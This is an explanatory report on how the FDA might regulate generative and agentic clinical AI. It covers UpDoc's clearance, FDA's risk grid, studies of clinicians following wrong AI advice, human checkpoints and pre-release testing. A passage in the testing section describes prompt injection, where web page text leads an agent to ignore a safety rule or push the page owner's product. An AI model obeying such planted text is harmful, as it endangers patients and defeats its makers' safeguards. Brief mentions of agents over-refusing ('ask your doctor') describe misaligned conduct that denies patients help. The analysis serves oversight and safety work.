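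UpDoc's announcement also describes a much broader product than the clearance letter does. The company's platform facilitates laboratory orders, coordinates with care teams and writes in the patient's record, and its chief executive looks forward to clinicians deploying agents that "complete tasks autonomously on their behalf". Some of these functions may fall outside the device definition, so the company may not be breaking any rule. But a hospital that buys an "FDA-cleared agentic clinical AI platform" could easily assume that FDA reviewed all of it, when the stated purpose covers only insulin management.

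### Has FDA authorised a generative AI device?

US health department spokesperson Grace Davis Jamison told MedTech Dive that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none enabled by generative AI. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) dates the article to 9 September 2026, eleven weeks after UpDoc's announcement. The article also quotes UpDoc's chief executive and describes the company as using agentic AI, but does not mention that this contradicts Jamison's statement.

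The two sides may be counting different things, though this is inference. UpDoc counts any cleared product in which patients talk to a language model. The department may count only devices whose medical output is itself AI-generated, or "derived synthetic content" in the FDA wording that Eglovitch quotes. A formula produces UpDoc's doses, so under that definition its language model is a way of entering data, much like d-Nav's keypad.

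Another clearance fits this explanation. In January 2026 Aidoc (2026), a medical imaging company, announced FDA clearance of a triage product built on a foundation model. The department evidently didn't count that as generative either, presumably because triage software sorts scans by urgency rather than writing anything new. The explanation is weaker for UpDoc, whose agent replies to users. The department has a better case if those replies come from fixed templates than if a language model composes them, since they would then be generated text in any ordinary sense.

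A simpler possibility is that the department missed UpDoc, since a search of the clearance documents for "generative AI" would find nothing. On the day of the announcement, Innolitics raised another possibility, that UpDoc might be referring to a newer clearance not yet in FDA's database. But *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, an alert from the law firm McGuireWoods, connects the announcement to the December letter, as does Steptoe. A second clearance with more agentic functions would also make the department's statement harder to explain.

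Whichever explanation is right, the clearance is a weak precedent for software that composes its own medical advice, because the FDA compared UpDoc with a dose calculator and cleared it as one.

### What an agent loses in this design

If the company behind the blood-pressure agent copied UpDoc, the clinic would prescribe a sequence of lisinopril doses in advance: 10, 20, then 40 milligrams. It would also set a target blood pressure and a potassium level above which the software must stop. The language model would ask about missed doses and record the answers, and fixed code would determine when to move to the next dose. A patient averaging 152/94 would go up to 20 milligrams, as the original agent proposed, but the result wouldn't depend on which web page the agent opened.

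The two designs would respond differently if a patient developed a dry cough, a common side effect of lisinopril. The original agent could find the first mention of the cough in the notes, look up the alternatives and draft a switch to another drug. The copy would lock and refer the patient to the clinic unless the clinician had planned for a cough. Clinicians can't write a rule for every combination of diseases and medicines, so patients with several conditions would probably trigger the lock most often. They are also the patients an agent that reads the whole record could help most.

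How much this reduces usefulness depends on how often patients leave the protocol, and UpDoc's public FDA documents contain no figure for how often it locks. The loss may be small for routine dose changes, because much of the benefit would come from checking on people between appointments and adjusting doses promptly, and neither requires a model that can choose its own tools. But those routine tasks also need a language model least. D-Nav was calculating insulin doses on a phone in 2019, so the model mainly adds an easier way to report data and receive instructions. That helps people who struggle with forms and keypads, but it is a small part of what an agent can do.

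The law doesn't require every product to be this narrow. UpDoc had to resemble an existing device because it used the 510(k) route, and Innolitics advises developers to keep clinical logic deterministic "unless you want a De Novo". A company with a less restricted agent could take the De Novo or premarket approval route and provide evidence for the agent itself, though Suzanne Levy Friedman, the Honigman lawyer, told MedTech Dive that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". Either route would cost more, and the company couldn't know beforehand what evidence FDA would accept.

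### Products that would go further

Several companies are developing devices in which generative AI would produce the medical content itself, and FDA has given some of them *breakthrough designation*. The Congressional Research Service reports that RecovryAI received it in March 2026 for a clinical application that patients use directly. According to MedTech Dive, Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners each have the designation for features that interpret chest X-rays and draft the report. Modella AI has it for a tool that analyses pathology images together with clinical data.

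FDA's Breakthrough Device designation is for devices that could treat or diagnose life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions more effectively than existing options. It gives the maker earlier and more frequent contact with FDA's reviewers, and priority review when it submits the product. It doesn't authorize sales, and the device must still meet the usual standard of safety and effectiveness. FDA grants the designation on a reasonable expectation of benefit, often before the main evidence exists, so a company that advertises it has FDA's interest but not a finding that the product works.

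These products would be a harder test of the rules than UpDoc was. In a drafted X-ray report, the model's own text is the medical output, with no equivalent of UpDoc's dosing formula behind it. The main protection against a missed or invented fracture is the radiologist who reads the draft. To authorise such a device, FDA would have to judge the quality of open-ended text, which it could avoid with UpDoc. Limbic, whose voice agent delivers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone, is taking part in an FDA pilot called TEMPO that exempts participants from premarket authorisation while they collect data.

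The German company Validated Medical Information obtained a European CE mark in 2025 for Prof. Valmed, a class IIb device that supports health professionals' clinical decisions. A language model answers their questions using a library of vetted medical documents. The model has more freedom than UpDoc's because it composes the medical answer, but it can't browse the web, and a professional decides what to do with the answer.

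### FDA's discussion paper

The August 2026 discussion paper is FDA's first broad account of how it might judge generative devices. It followed two meetings of the agency's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts. The committee's first meeting, in November 2024, covered oversight of generative devices throughout their life, and the November 2025 meeting covered digital mental health devices. Covington reports that many in the industry then expected draft guidance.

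FDA instead published 26 questions. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, groups them under risk assessment, evaluation before release, monitoring after release, information about foundation models, and agentic systems. The paper sketches possible answers, including a grid for rating risk and a form of testing loosely modelled on how doctors train and prove their competence. FDA states that it isn't communicating expectations, even proposed ones, about the evidence in future submissions, so a company that designed its tests around the paper would have no assurance that FDA would accept them.

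FDA has not said whether current law permits the paper's approaches, which matters most for the comparison with doctors. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices capable of performing a doctor's duties. The wider debate about FDA's powers predates the paper. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that FDA tell Congress what legal changes it needed to oversee AI devices. Congress later ordered FDA to report on whether it needed new powers to monitor AI devices after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that others consider the existing powers adequate, partly because FDA can already exempt some class II device types from premarket notification.

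Comments on the paper, which the health department says will inform future guidance, closed on 19 October. There were more than 500, according to *GenAI* by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) lists patients, health care providers and device companies among the respondents. FDA has also listed guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices among the documents it is preparing for the current fiscal year.

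Based on FDA's handling of earlier AI devices, Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years. FDA published a discussion paper on those devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later. In the meantime it made policy through individual decisions, authorising the first predetermined change control plans as early as 2020, before Congress had explicitly provided for them. If generative devices follow the same course, developers will learn more from the first authorised report-drafting tool than from the discussion paper.

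## What changes when an agent acts instead of advising?

A radiologist who receives an AI-drafted X-ray report can correct it before anyone treats the patient. Much clinical software relies on a professional to read the output and reject it if it looks wrong. The American exclusion for decision support depends on whether professionals can independently review a recommendation, and the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Review works only if the professional sees the output before it takes effect, knows enough to judge it, and makes the effort to do so. Researchers have mostly tested whether doctors who see wrong advice reject it.

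### What doctors do with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan that ran from June to August 2025. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI and checking its output, diagnosed six written cases. Half could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The other half could consult similar recommendations, but researchers had planted errors in three of the six. Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. Nobody had to use the advice, yet about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The scores cover all six cases, so the difference on the three with flawed advice was probably larger. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether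 flawed advice was worse than none.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a system they built that searches guidelines and textbooks and cites the passages it used. For this experiment it ran on Llama-4 Scout, a model Meta released in 2025. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer, rated whether each cited passage supported it, and answered again. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as doctors changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

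When a doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer about 65% of the time. Doctors who thought no cited passage supported CORA's wrong answer kept their own answer 23 times out of 25, but those who thought at least one did kept theirs only 8 times out of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign convincing citations at random, so harder questions may explain both the convincing citations and the doctors' doubt. But the study also made doctors read and rate every passage, with the relevant sentences highlighted, which few clinics would require.

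A doctor and an AI assistant can make the same error without the doctor having deferred to the assistant. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. The doctors saw suggestions from an assistant built on GPT-4o in some consultations, while in the rest it ran unseen in the background. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they had seen it and 38.8% of the time if they hadn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. The assistant improved diagnosis overall, with the right answer among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of the others. The assistant's maker is listed among the authors' affiliations.

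Other studies found that review mostly worked. In the lung pathology trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and pathologists adopted its error to harmful effect in 12 of those. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts used AI help to judge whether samples exceeded a 25% threshold for tumour cells. They abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so this percentage can't be compared with CORA's figures. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

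The reassuring evidence from real clinics is more limited. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that assisted with consultations. In statistical analysis, the notes of doctors who had its help were barely distinguishable from those of doctors who didn't. This suggests that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught a wrong one.

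Pathologists may do well partly because they have the slide in front of them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an output as it becomes harder to verify. But people can defer to a wrong output even with the evidence on screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a pretend AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Even very experienced readers rated only 45.5% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right. An agent that proposes sensible doses for months could build the same trust.

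### Where review misses an agent's mistakes

These experiments tested single answers or diagnoses, and there is much less evidence about agents that work through many steps. *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a systematic review of 58 sources, only 12 of which examined agents in a strict sense. It concludes that multi-step work, outside tools and lasting memory may help errors spread, but nobody has measured by how much.

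For example, suppose the blood-pressure agent looks up the patient's potassium and retrieves a normal result from fourteen months ago. It misses last week's high result because the laboratory filed it under a different name. The agent then checks for interactions, consults a guideline and drafts an increase to 20 milligrams of lisinopril, noting "potassium normal". Every later step is reasonable given that result. The clinician sees a tidy proposal and would have to open the laboratory record to find the mistake.

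A clinician with sixty drafts in the morning queue, each with five links, is unlikely to open all 300. CORA's results suggest that a relevant-looking source can make a wrong answer more persuasive. An agent can also make its work look familiar. *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports the company's description of a product that creates clinical orders from conversations between patients and clinicians, taking account of the physician's favourite orders. This saves effort when the order is right, but a wrong order may look just like the one the physician would have written.

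In the version that sends orders straight to the pharmacy, the clinician learns of a wrong dose only after the order is sent. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) calls this "human-on-the-loop" oversight and compares the human to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student turns up at the office. The drafting version shares some of this weakness. It can't order a drug, but it messages patients directly, and a clinician who reads the exchange the next morning can't take back what it told them.

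Removing the reviewer could still benefit some patients. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials, two of them using GPT-4, in which doctors with a language model's help did not reliably outperform the model alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found under-reliance, where clinicians dismiss good advice, as well as over-reliance. A patient whose blood pressure averages 152/94 also gains nothing while a correct draft waits for a signature. But test cases generally give the doctor and the model the same information. In a clinic, the doctor may know something the model doesn't, such as a fall last month that the patient mentioned to nobody else.

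### FDA's two axes

FDA's August discussion paper outlines a grid for rating the risk of each function of a generative AI device. The first axis is what the function does, which Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) divides into four categories. A *non-directive* function gives information, such as a score for the risk of a future cardiovascular event. An *action-directing* function pushes someone towards a particular step, for example by strongly urging them to seek emergency care. The remaining two categories are for functions that act, either under a health professional's supervision or fully autonomously. The second axis is how much harm could result if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

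To show that autonomy alone doesn't determine risk, FDA compares two devices that act on their own. One prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat. The other starts thrombolysis, which dissolves blood clots, for a stroke. An unsuitable antibiotic will usually cause a rash or an upset stomach, though a severe allergic reaction is possible. Thrombolysis can kill a patient whose stroke was caused by bleeding, so the second device ranks much higher on the axis of harm.

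Advice can be high-risk too. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that FDA places a suggestion of hydrocortisone for poison ivy low on the grid, but places advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or on how to adjust long-acting insulin, high on it. FDA is also considering higher placements for measurements that users can't check, and for advice to patients or generalists where a specialist would be better able to spot an error.

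Lenz likens the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, in which risk combines the probability and severity of harm. On this reading, more autonomy makes harm more probable because fewer people can catch errors. But the probability of harm also depends on how often the product errs. If a supervised tool is wrong in one case in 20 and its reviewers catch two thirds of the errors, one case in 60 still goes wrong, compared with one in 200 for an autonomous tool with that error rate. The grid is therefore more useful for deciding how much evidence to demand than for comparing the safety of finished products.

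### Disclaimers and drifting conversations

Many chatbots end their answers with "talk to your doctor", but in FDA's view this may not make an answer that tells the patient what to do any less directive. Suppose the blood-pressure agent writes: "Your readings are still high on 10 milligrams, and many people in your position take 20. Talk to your doctor." The patient has a box of 10-milligram tablets in the kitchen and can take two tonight. Mentioning the doctor changes neither the advice nor the harm if the advice is wrong. Hall Render notes that an output can become more directive as it gets more specific or personal, even if it avoids words like "should" and "recommend".

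The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, agrees with FDA that disclaimers won't lower a product's placement, but objects that this position doesn't show makers what would. It wants objective criteria and worked examples for both axes, because otherwise two companies could describe similar products differently and FDA's reviewers would have no common standard for judging them.

FDA is considering judging conversational products on whole, realistic conversations. Criteria for single answers would not be enough, because a chat that begins with general information can drift into telling the patient what to take. Tests of whole conversations would need to include persistent and frightened patients as well as people who ask one factual question and leave.

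The Chamber also opposes treating patient-facing functions as riskier by default. It wants the harm axis to account for any human who reviews the output before treatment, and for that person's qualifications. Output that a patient will discuss at the next appointment is less dangerous than an instruction to change tonight's dose. But the activity axis already lowers the rating for supervision, so counting it on the harm axis too would lower the rating twice for the same reviewer. The evidence on wrong advice gives little reason to do that.

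### Placing the blood-pressure agent

The version that sends prescriptions to the pharmacy clearly counts as autonomous action on the activity axis. The drafting version is harder to place. It only proposes a dose, which suggests action-directing information, but it also prepares an order that takes effect with one click, which looks more like supervised action. Supervised action seems the better fit because the clinician is approving the agent's work rather than writing a prescription from its advice.

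The Chamber's warning about abrupt thresholds applies here. If FDA required a clinical study for supervised action but not for action-directing information, the company could remove the "sign" button and make clinicians retype the dose. The agent would move to a lower position even though its model, data and proposed treatment had not changed, and the retyping would add a source of error.

How much harm the agent could cause depends on the patient. A mistaken dose increase to 20 milligrams might make a healthy 45-year-old dizzy, but it could contribute to a dangerous heart rhythm in someone with kidney disease and high potassium. A maker who excluded such patients could justify a lower harm rating, provided the agent reliably recognised them.

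A single session can also cover several positions. FDA hasn't placed a product like this one, but its examples suggest something like the following.

| What the agent does | Activity | Harm if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explains what lisinopril does | Non-directive | Limited |
| Calculates kidney function from a blood test | Non-directive | Moderate, because the patient can't check the figure |
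| Tells the patient to avoid ibuprofen, which can raise blood pressure | Action-directing | Limited |
| Prepares or sends an order for 20 milligrams | Supervised or autonomous action, depending on the version | Moderate for most patients |
| Answers when the patient mentions chest pain | Action-directing | Severe |

The most dangerous step in this session is the reply about chest pain, which goes directly to the patient in both versions. The clinician's signature on the drug order doesn't make that reply safer. Sending everyone with chest pain to hospital wouldn't solve the problem, since FDA also counts needless escalation as a harm.

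If FDA rated a whole agent by its riskiest step, almost any agent that talks freely with patients would rank as severe, because a patient can mention chest pain to any of them. The grid would then barely distinguish between these agents. FDA intends the grid for individual functions, but in an agent the same model performs most of the functions. The maker can prevent pharmacy orders by leaving out that tool, but it has no equivalent way to keep a conversation non-directive. Weissman and colleagues found that written instructions often failed to do so in emergencies.

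Even if the company knew where its product belonged on the grid, it wouldn't know what FDA required. Covington points out that FDA hasn't linked the grid to device classes I, II and III or specified a level of scrutiny for each region. The company could put its pharmacy version near the autonomous end and still not know whether it needed full premarket approval. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the omission is deliberate and describes the grid as a heuristic that doesn't determine whether a product is a device or what class it belongs to. The Chamber wants to keep it that way, because the law already determines a device's class and route to market and the grid could become a second classification system. That is a fair reason not to let the grid determine a device's class, but FDA could still publish examples of the evidence it would expect for different placements.

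### Checkpoints before irreversible actions

FDA has not proposed separate rules for agents. According to Arnold & Porter, it has asked whether fewer opportunities for human review call for additional evaluation. Innolitics reports that FDA might test, among other things, whether an agent stops for a human before taking an irreversible action. A regulator could go further and require agents to stop.

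A checkpoint is most dependable when the software around the model enforces it. If the pharmacy connection works only with a clinician's signature, the model can't skip the step by misreading its instructions or following a misleading web page. The checkpoint also records who approved what and lets the clinician add information the agent lacks. But it would turn the pharmacy version back into the drafting version, so the clinic would lose some of the speed that made the pharmacy version attractive.

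The number of errors that clinician review would stop depends on the reviewers. Suppose the agent drafts 1,000 dose changes and 50 are wrong. If clinicians rejected wrong drafts as often as the doctors in Chanda's study resisted CORA's wrong answers, about 18 would get through. If every wrong draft came with a convincing citation, about 33 would. Those rates come from a small study of doctors who had already reached the right answer on their own. A clinician who starts by reading the agent's draft might catch fewer errors.

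*From model failure to system harm* cites recent work on what meaningful oversight requires beyond a clinician's presence: the knowledge to judge the output, enough mental room to think about it, the authority to decide, and a real chance to intervene. A required signature guarantees at most the authority and the chance. The clinic has to provide time to think, and the maker has to show the information that matters, such as the date of the potassium result. More explanation doesn't necessarily help. In a study of 457 clinicians described in the same article, biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations gave no significant protection. Asking clinicians to choose a dose before they see the agent's proposal might help more, though it would take longer.

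The word "irreversible" also needs a definition. A narrow definition might exempt the pharmacy order, because a clinic can cancel a prescription until the patient takes the tablets. A broad one might cover every message to a patient, since a message can't be undone once it has been read, and clinicians would then have to approve thousands of routine questions about missed doses. The maker could require approval only for messages that recommend something, but the program would first have to recognise them, which becomes difficult as a conversation drifts.

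Checkpoints also can't catch what an agent fails to do. If the blood-pressure agent overlooks a dangerous reading or decides to check again in three months, it drafts no order and the clinician has nothing to reject. To find those patients, someone has to review the cases the agent didn't flag.

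## Can an agent with open-ended actions be tested before release?

A clinician who sees only the agent's drafts can't notice a dangerous reading that the agent overlooked. A tester can check for this failure by writing a case that contains such a reading and seeing whether the agent responds. How well the result predicts the agent's performance with real patients depends on how closely the test cases resemble the ones it will handle in use. For most AI devices now on the market, testers can determine this fairly easily.

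### Testing an image classifier

Suppose a company wants to validate a program that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. It runs the program on 400 stored images that radiologists have already read, 100 with a collapsed lung and 300 without. The program flags 94 of the 100, so its *sensitivity*, the share of real cases it finds, is 94%. It wrongly flags 15 of the 300, so its *specificity*, the share of cases without the condition that it correctly leaves unflagged, is 95%. A statistician can calculate margins of error (the true sensitivity probably lies between 87% and 98%), and a reviewer can compare both figures with those of an earlier device.

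The method works because every input is an X-ray, every X-ray has a known answer, and the program can only flag an image or not flag it. The program also gives the same output whenever it receives the same image. FDA's 2024 briefing describes models that don't generate content as generally reproducible, even when nobody can fully explain them.

The blood-pressure agent has none of these properties. Its input is a patient's record, a conversation and its search results, and according to the briefing, a chatbot may receive a combination of inputs that never came up in development. Many cases, including the patient who averages 152/94, have more than one acceptable answer, and the agent may give a different one when it sees the same case again. In a passage Eglovitch quotes, FDA wrote that the range of inputs and outputs for generative devices "may be too large for such testing to be practical".

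### How many tests are enough?

The agent has twelve tools. If it makes eight tool calls in a session and can choose any tool each time, there are 12⁸ possible sequences, or about 430 million. A tester who ran one every second would need more than thirteen years. This figure includes many sequences that a tester could skip, since most make no sense, such as eight kidney calculations in a row. But it also undercounts the possible sessions, because it ignores what the agent types into the search box, which page it opens and what the patient replies.

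Testers can estimate how often an agent makes a serious error by running a random sample of encounters, even when the number of possible paths is huge. Pollsters estimate the opinion of a whole country from a few thousand people in the same way, because their precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population. Common errors will show up quickly, but rare ones may not.

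Suppose the company runs 3,000 independent encounters and finds no serious errors. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding none would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly 1 in 1,000. An agent that handled 100,000 encounters a year could still make close to 100 serious errors. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 encounters without a serious error. A single serious error among the original 3,000 would raise the limit to about 1 in 630.

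The encounters also have to be independent. Running sixty cases fifty times each produces 3,000 runs but covers only sixty patients. The repeats measure how much the agent's answers vary for the same case, but they provide little evidence of how it would treat a new patient.

Finally, the limit applies to the mix of patients in the test. If 1% of them have serious kidney disease, 3,000 encounters include 30 such patients, and even if the agent makes no errors with those 30, its error rate in that group could be nearly 10%. Testers can add more patients with kidney disease, but they can do this only for dangers they have thought of, and an agent that accepts any request will encounter others.

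### What live web pages add

Testers can't keep the web constant while they test an agent that browses it. The company could save copies of web pages and replay them during the test, which would make the results repeatable. But the agent chooses its own search terms, so sooner or later it will ask for a page that nobody saved. Even a complete set of copies would only show how the agent handled the web as it was on one day. If the company tests on the live web instead, two runs of the same case can differ because a website changed overnight, and a regulator can't reproduce either run.

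How the agent judges the quality of pages is easier to test. Testers can put an outdated guideline next to the current one, or a supplement seller's blog next to a cardiology society's advice, and see which the agent relies on. They can also check whether it points out that sources conflict. The company then learns how the agent judges sources in general, which probably carries over to new pages better than any particular answer does.

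Some web pages contain text that a model wrongly treats as instructions, a problem known as *prompt injection*. The model receives its maker's instructions and the page's contents as one body of text and cannot always tell them apart. An agent that follows the page's text might ignore a safety rule or recommend a product that the page's owner sells.

The arithmetic of the clean 3,000 encounters doesn't apply here because it assumes that test cases and real cases come from the same pool. Someone who wants to misdirect an agent can keep trying until something works and then use it repeatedly. A clean test shows only that the agent resisted its testers' attempts. The company gets more assurance from limiting what a misdirected agent can do. For instance, it can test the required signature on pharmacy orders like any other code, but no such control covers the messages the agent sends to patients.

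### An exam in ten parts

According to Innolitics, FDA reasons in its August discussion paper that nobody can test a device with open-ended inputs on every scenario, but that regulators could borrow medicine's approach and test a sample of the device's abilities. Medical schools face a similar problem because they can't examine a student on every patient the student will ever treat. Others had already proposed licensing AI much as states license doctors, and FDA is considering how to adapt the idea to device law. Axios, in *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026), summarised the approach as setting benchmarks and then confirming performance in clinical settings.

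FDA calls the first part device benchmarking. According to Wilson Sonsini, a benchmark here is a well-defined, published and reusable test that measures performance at one point in time, although makers could add their own tests. FDA lists ten elements, in four groups, that these tests should cover. The right-hand column below applies each element to the blood-pressure agent.

| Group | Element | A possible test case |
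|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger and escalating | The patient mentions chest pain in the ninth message of a chat about tablets |
| Safety | Staying within scope | A user pleads for advice about a child's fever |
| Safety | Expressing uncertainty and deferring to clinicians | Two current guidelines give different blood-pressure targets |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | The patient is pregnant, which rules out lisinopril |
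| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | The patient has stopped taking the tablets but says so only if asked |
| Clinical proficiency | Working with numbers | The cuff reports 15/94, which can't be right |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | The patient reads poorly and has to understand a new dose |
| Generalizability | Robustness and reproducibility | Testers run one case fifty times with reworded messages |
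| Generalizability | Performance across groups | Patients describe the same symptoms in different dialects |
| Agentic conduct | Planning, tool use and checkpoints | The laboratory tool returns an error instead of a potassium result |

The maker would choose among these elements according to the device's intended use and risk, and would fix its methods and pass marks before testing. It would base the marking scheme on guidelines or have experts validate it. The graders would be independent of both the maker and the company that supplied the model. Innolitics reports that FDA would count excessive refusals as a failure of scope, so a blood-pressure agent that answered every question with "ask your doctor" would do badly.

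The list covers conversation better than action. Seven of the ten elements belong to safety and clinical proficiency, and most of those would suit a chatbot with no tools. Only one element covers planning within safe limits, noticing that a tool has failed, and stopping for a human before an irreversible step. Wilson Sonsini notes that FDA treats this element as an addition for agents, not as part of the baseline. For the version of the blood-pressure agent that sends orders to the pharmacy, much of the risk would fall under this element, so it would need many more test cases than the others.

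### Testing the finished product

Under FDA's approach, the maker would have to test the "final user-facing device", set up as customers will use it. The foundation model's own results wouldn't be enough. If the model scored 95% on a medical licensing exam, the blood-pressure company couldn't submit that score in place of testing its agent.

The reason, according to Wilson Sonsini, is that a device's performance also depends on its prompts, retrieval, guardrails, workflow and user interface. Two companies can rent the same model, and one may instruct it to ask about missed doses while the other doesn't. A retrieval fault can also cause bad advice even when the model's medical knowledge is sound. This happened in the example of the misfiled potassium result, where no test of the model alone would have exposed the error.

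This rule is sensible, but it's hard to say what an agent's finished product includes. The blood-pressure agent reads records that each clinic keeps in its own way. A lab test may have one name in the company's test system and another at a hospital in Ohio, so an agent that passed before release could fail on its first day there. The company could test at several clinics or require a standard record format, but it can't test every installation before it has any customers.

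Hospitals don't want to take on that work. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups are lobbying FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, on the grounds that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The makers are best equipped to evaluate the model, the instructions and the tools, but a clinic knows its own records better, so at least a short local check seems unavoidable.

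### From stored records to a prospective study

FDA accepts that benchmarks may not show how a device performs in real clinical use, so it is considering a second part, clinical confirmation, which could take five forms. Innolitics lists them in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure.

The least demanding test is *retrospective evaluation*, in which the maker runs the product on data from past patients, adding synthetic cases where real ones are scarce. For an X-ray program, this is close to the usual method. An agent is harder to test this way because it requests information. If the blood-pressure agent requests information about a past patient's missed doses, and no clinician asked about them at the time, the record contains no answer.

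In *shadow deployment*, the product runs on current patients while the maker records its outputs and hides them from the people giving care. The agent would encounter real laboratory names and gaps in the record without endangering anyone. But it couldn't message the patient, so the test would stop once it needed a reply. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has asked FDA for examples of when shadow testing would be reliable enough to support a review.

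*Standardised patient interactions* use trained actors, who can answer any question the agent asks. This method suits conversation well, but each session lasts half an hour, so it can't test how the agent manages a patient over months, as it is supposed to do.

In *clinician adjudication*, qualified clinicians judge how the product handled real cases, with or without knowing which output came from the AI. A *prospective study*, sometimes a randomised trial, follows patients who use the product. FDA says it might not always require one.

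A prospective study is the best way to find out whether patients' blood pressure falls, but it can easily miss rare harms. If none of 500 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1 in 170. Automated benchmarks can include thousands of dangerous cases at little cost, but they can't show whether patients get healthier. An agent that changes doses needs both kinds of test, and good trial results don't justify a limited benchmark.

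The maker also needs something to compare the results with. Wilson Sonsini reports that for open-ended outputs FDA mentions a clinical reference standard, a panel of qualified clinicians, or clinicians whose performance is typical of everyday practice. FDA also asks whether the comparison should sometimes be with the care patients would otherwise get, which might be a delayed specialist review or nothing. The choice could affect whether an agent passes, because one that adjusts doses a little less well than a hypertension specialist may still be much better for patients than a three-month wait for an appointment.

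For products that advise clinicians, the test may cover the clinician and the AI together. The company would then measure the decisions that clinicians sign after reading the agent's drafts. The results depend on who takes part, since volunteers with plenty of time for each draft will catch more errors than a clinician with sixty drafts waiting.

Lenz calls the five forms reasonable and says that other types of device have used them. Choosing sample sizes and statistical methods is harder. FDA has asked for advice on this and concedes that some of these studies may be too small to measure effectiveness in the traditional way.

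### Do test scores predict performance in use?

The clearest evidence of a gap between how language models perform when tested alone and how they perform with the public is a randomised trial in *Nature Medicine*. Bean and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all released in April or May 2024, and found that the models didn't help members of the public make better decisions. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports that the models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when researchers gave them the full case, but in less than 34.5% when members of the public described the same scenarios in their own words.

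The models had the same medical knowledge in both conditions, so the loss of about 60 points came from the conversation. People may leave out an important symptom or misunderstand what they read. A newer model might ask better questions and lose fewer points, so the 2024 percentages shouldn't be applied to products on sale now. The trial still shows that a test in which the researcher supplies all the facts can't measure how well a product obtains them. Tests with actors would have revealed the problem before release, as would benchmark cases in which the simulated patient volunteers very little.

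Many benchmarks have a similar weakness. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* cites a systematic review of 445 benchmarks, which found that they routinely lacked *construct validity*, meaning their tasks did not represent the ability they were supposed to measure. By September 2025, FDA had reached a similar view of AI devices in general. It said in a request for comments, described in RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*, that static benchmarks give a basic understanding of a device but don't effectively predict its behaviour in changing, real-world conditions.

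Recent models still have this problem. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), published in November, found that models recalled guidelines almost perfectly but made limited use of evidence for individual patients. The blood-pressure agent, for example, could know the guideline on lisinopril but not change the plan in response to this patient's potassium result. The researchers submitted each question only once, so they couldn't measure how much a model's answers varied between runs. They also didn't test doctors on the same questions, so we don't know whether the models used evidence less well than a typical clinician would.

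Evidence about agents is even weaker. Fan and colleagues mapped 557 studies of medical agents published between January 2022 and July 2026. Most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulated settings, stored data and small expert assessments. Researchers usually reported whether the final answer was accurate. They less consistently measured whether the agent worked reliably at each step, whether anyone could trace its evidence, and how it affected clinical work.

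Cusacovich and colleagues went further than most by testing their diagnostic assistant in simulated consultations, much like FDA's standardised patient interactions. But the assistant made suggestions to a doctor who was present throughout, so the results are weak evidence of how an agent would perform when working through a patient's record alone overnight.

### Leaked questions

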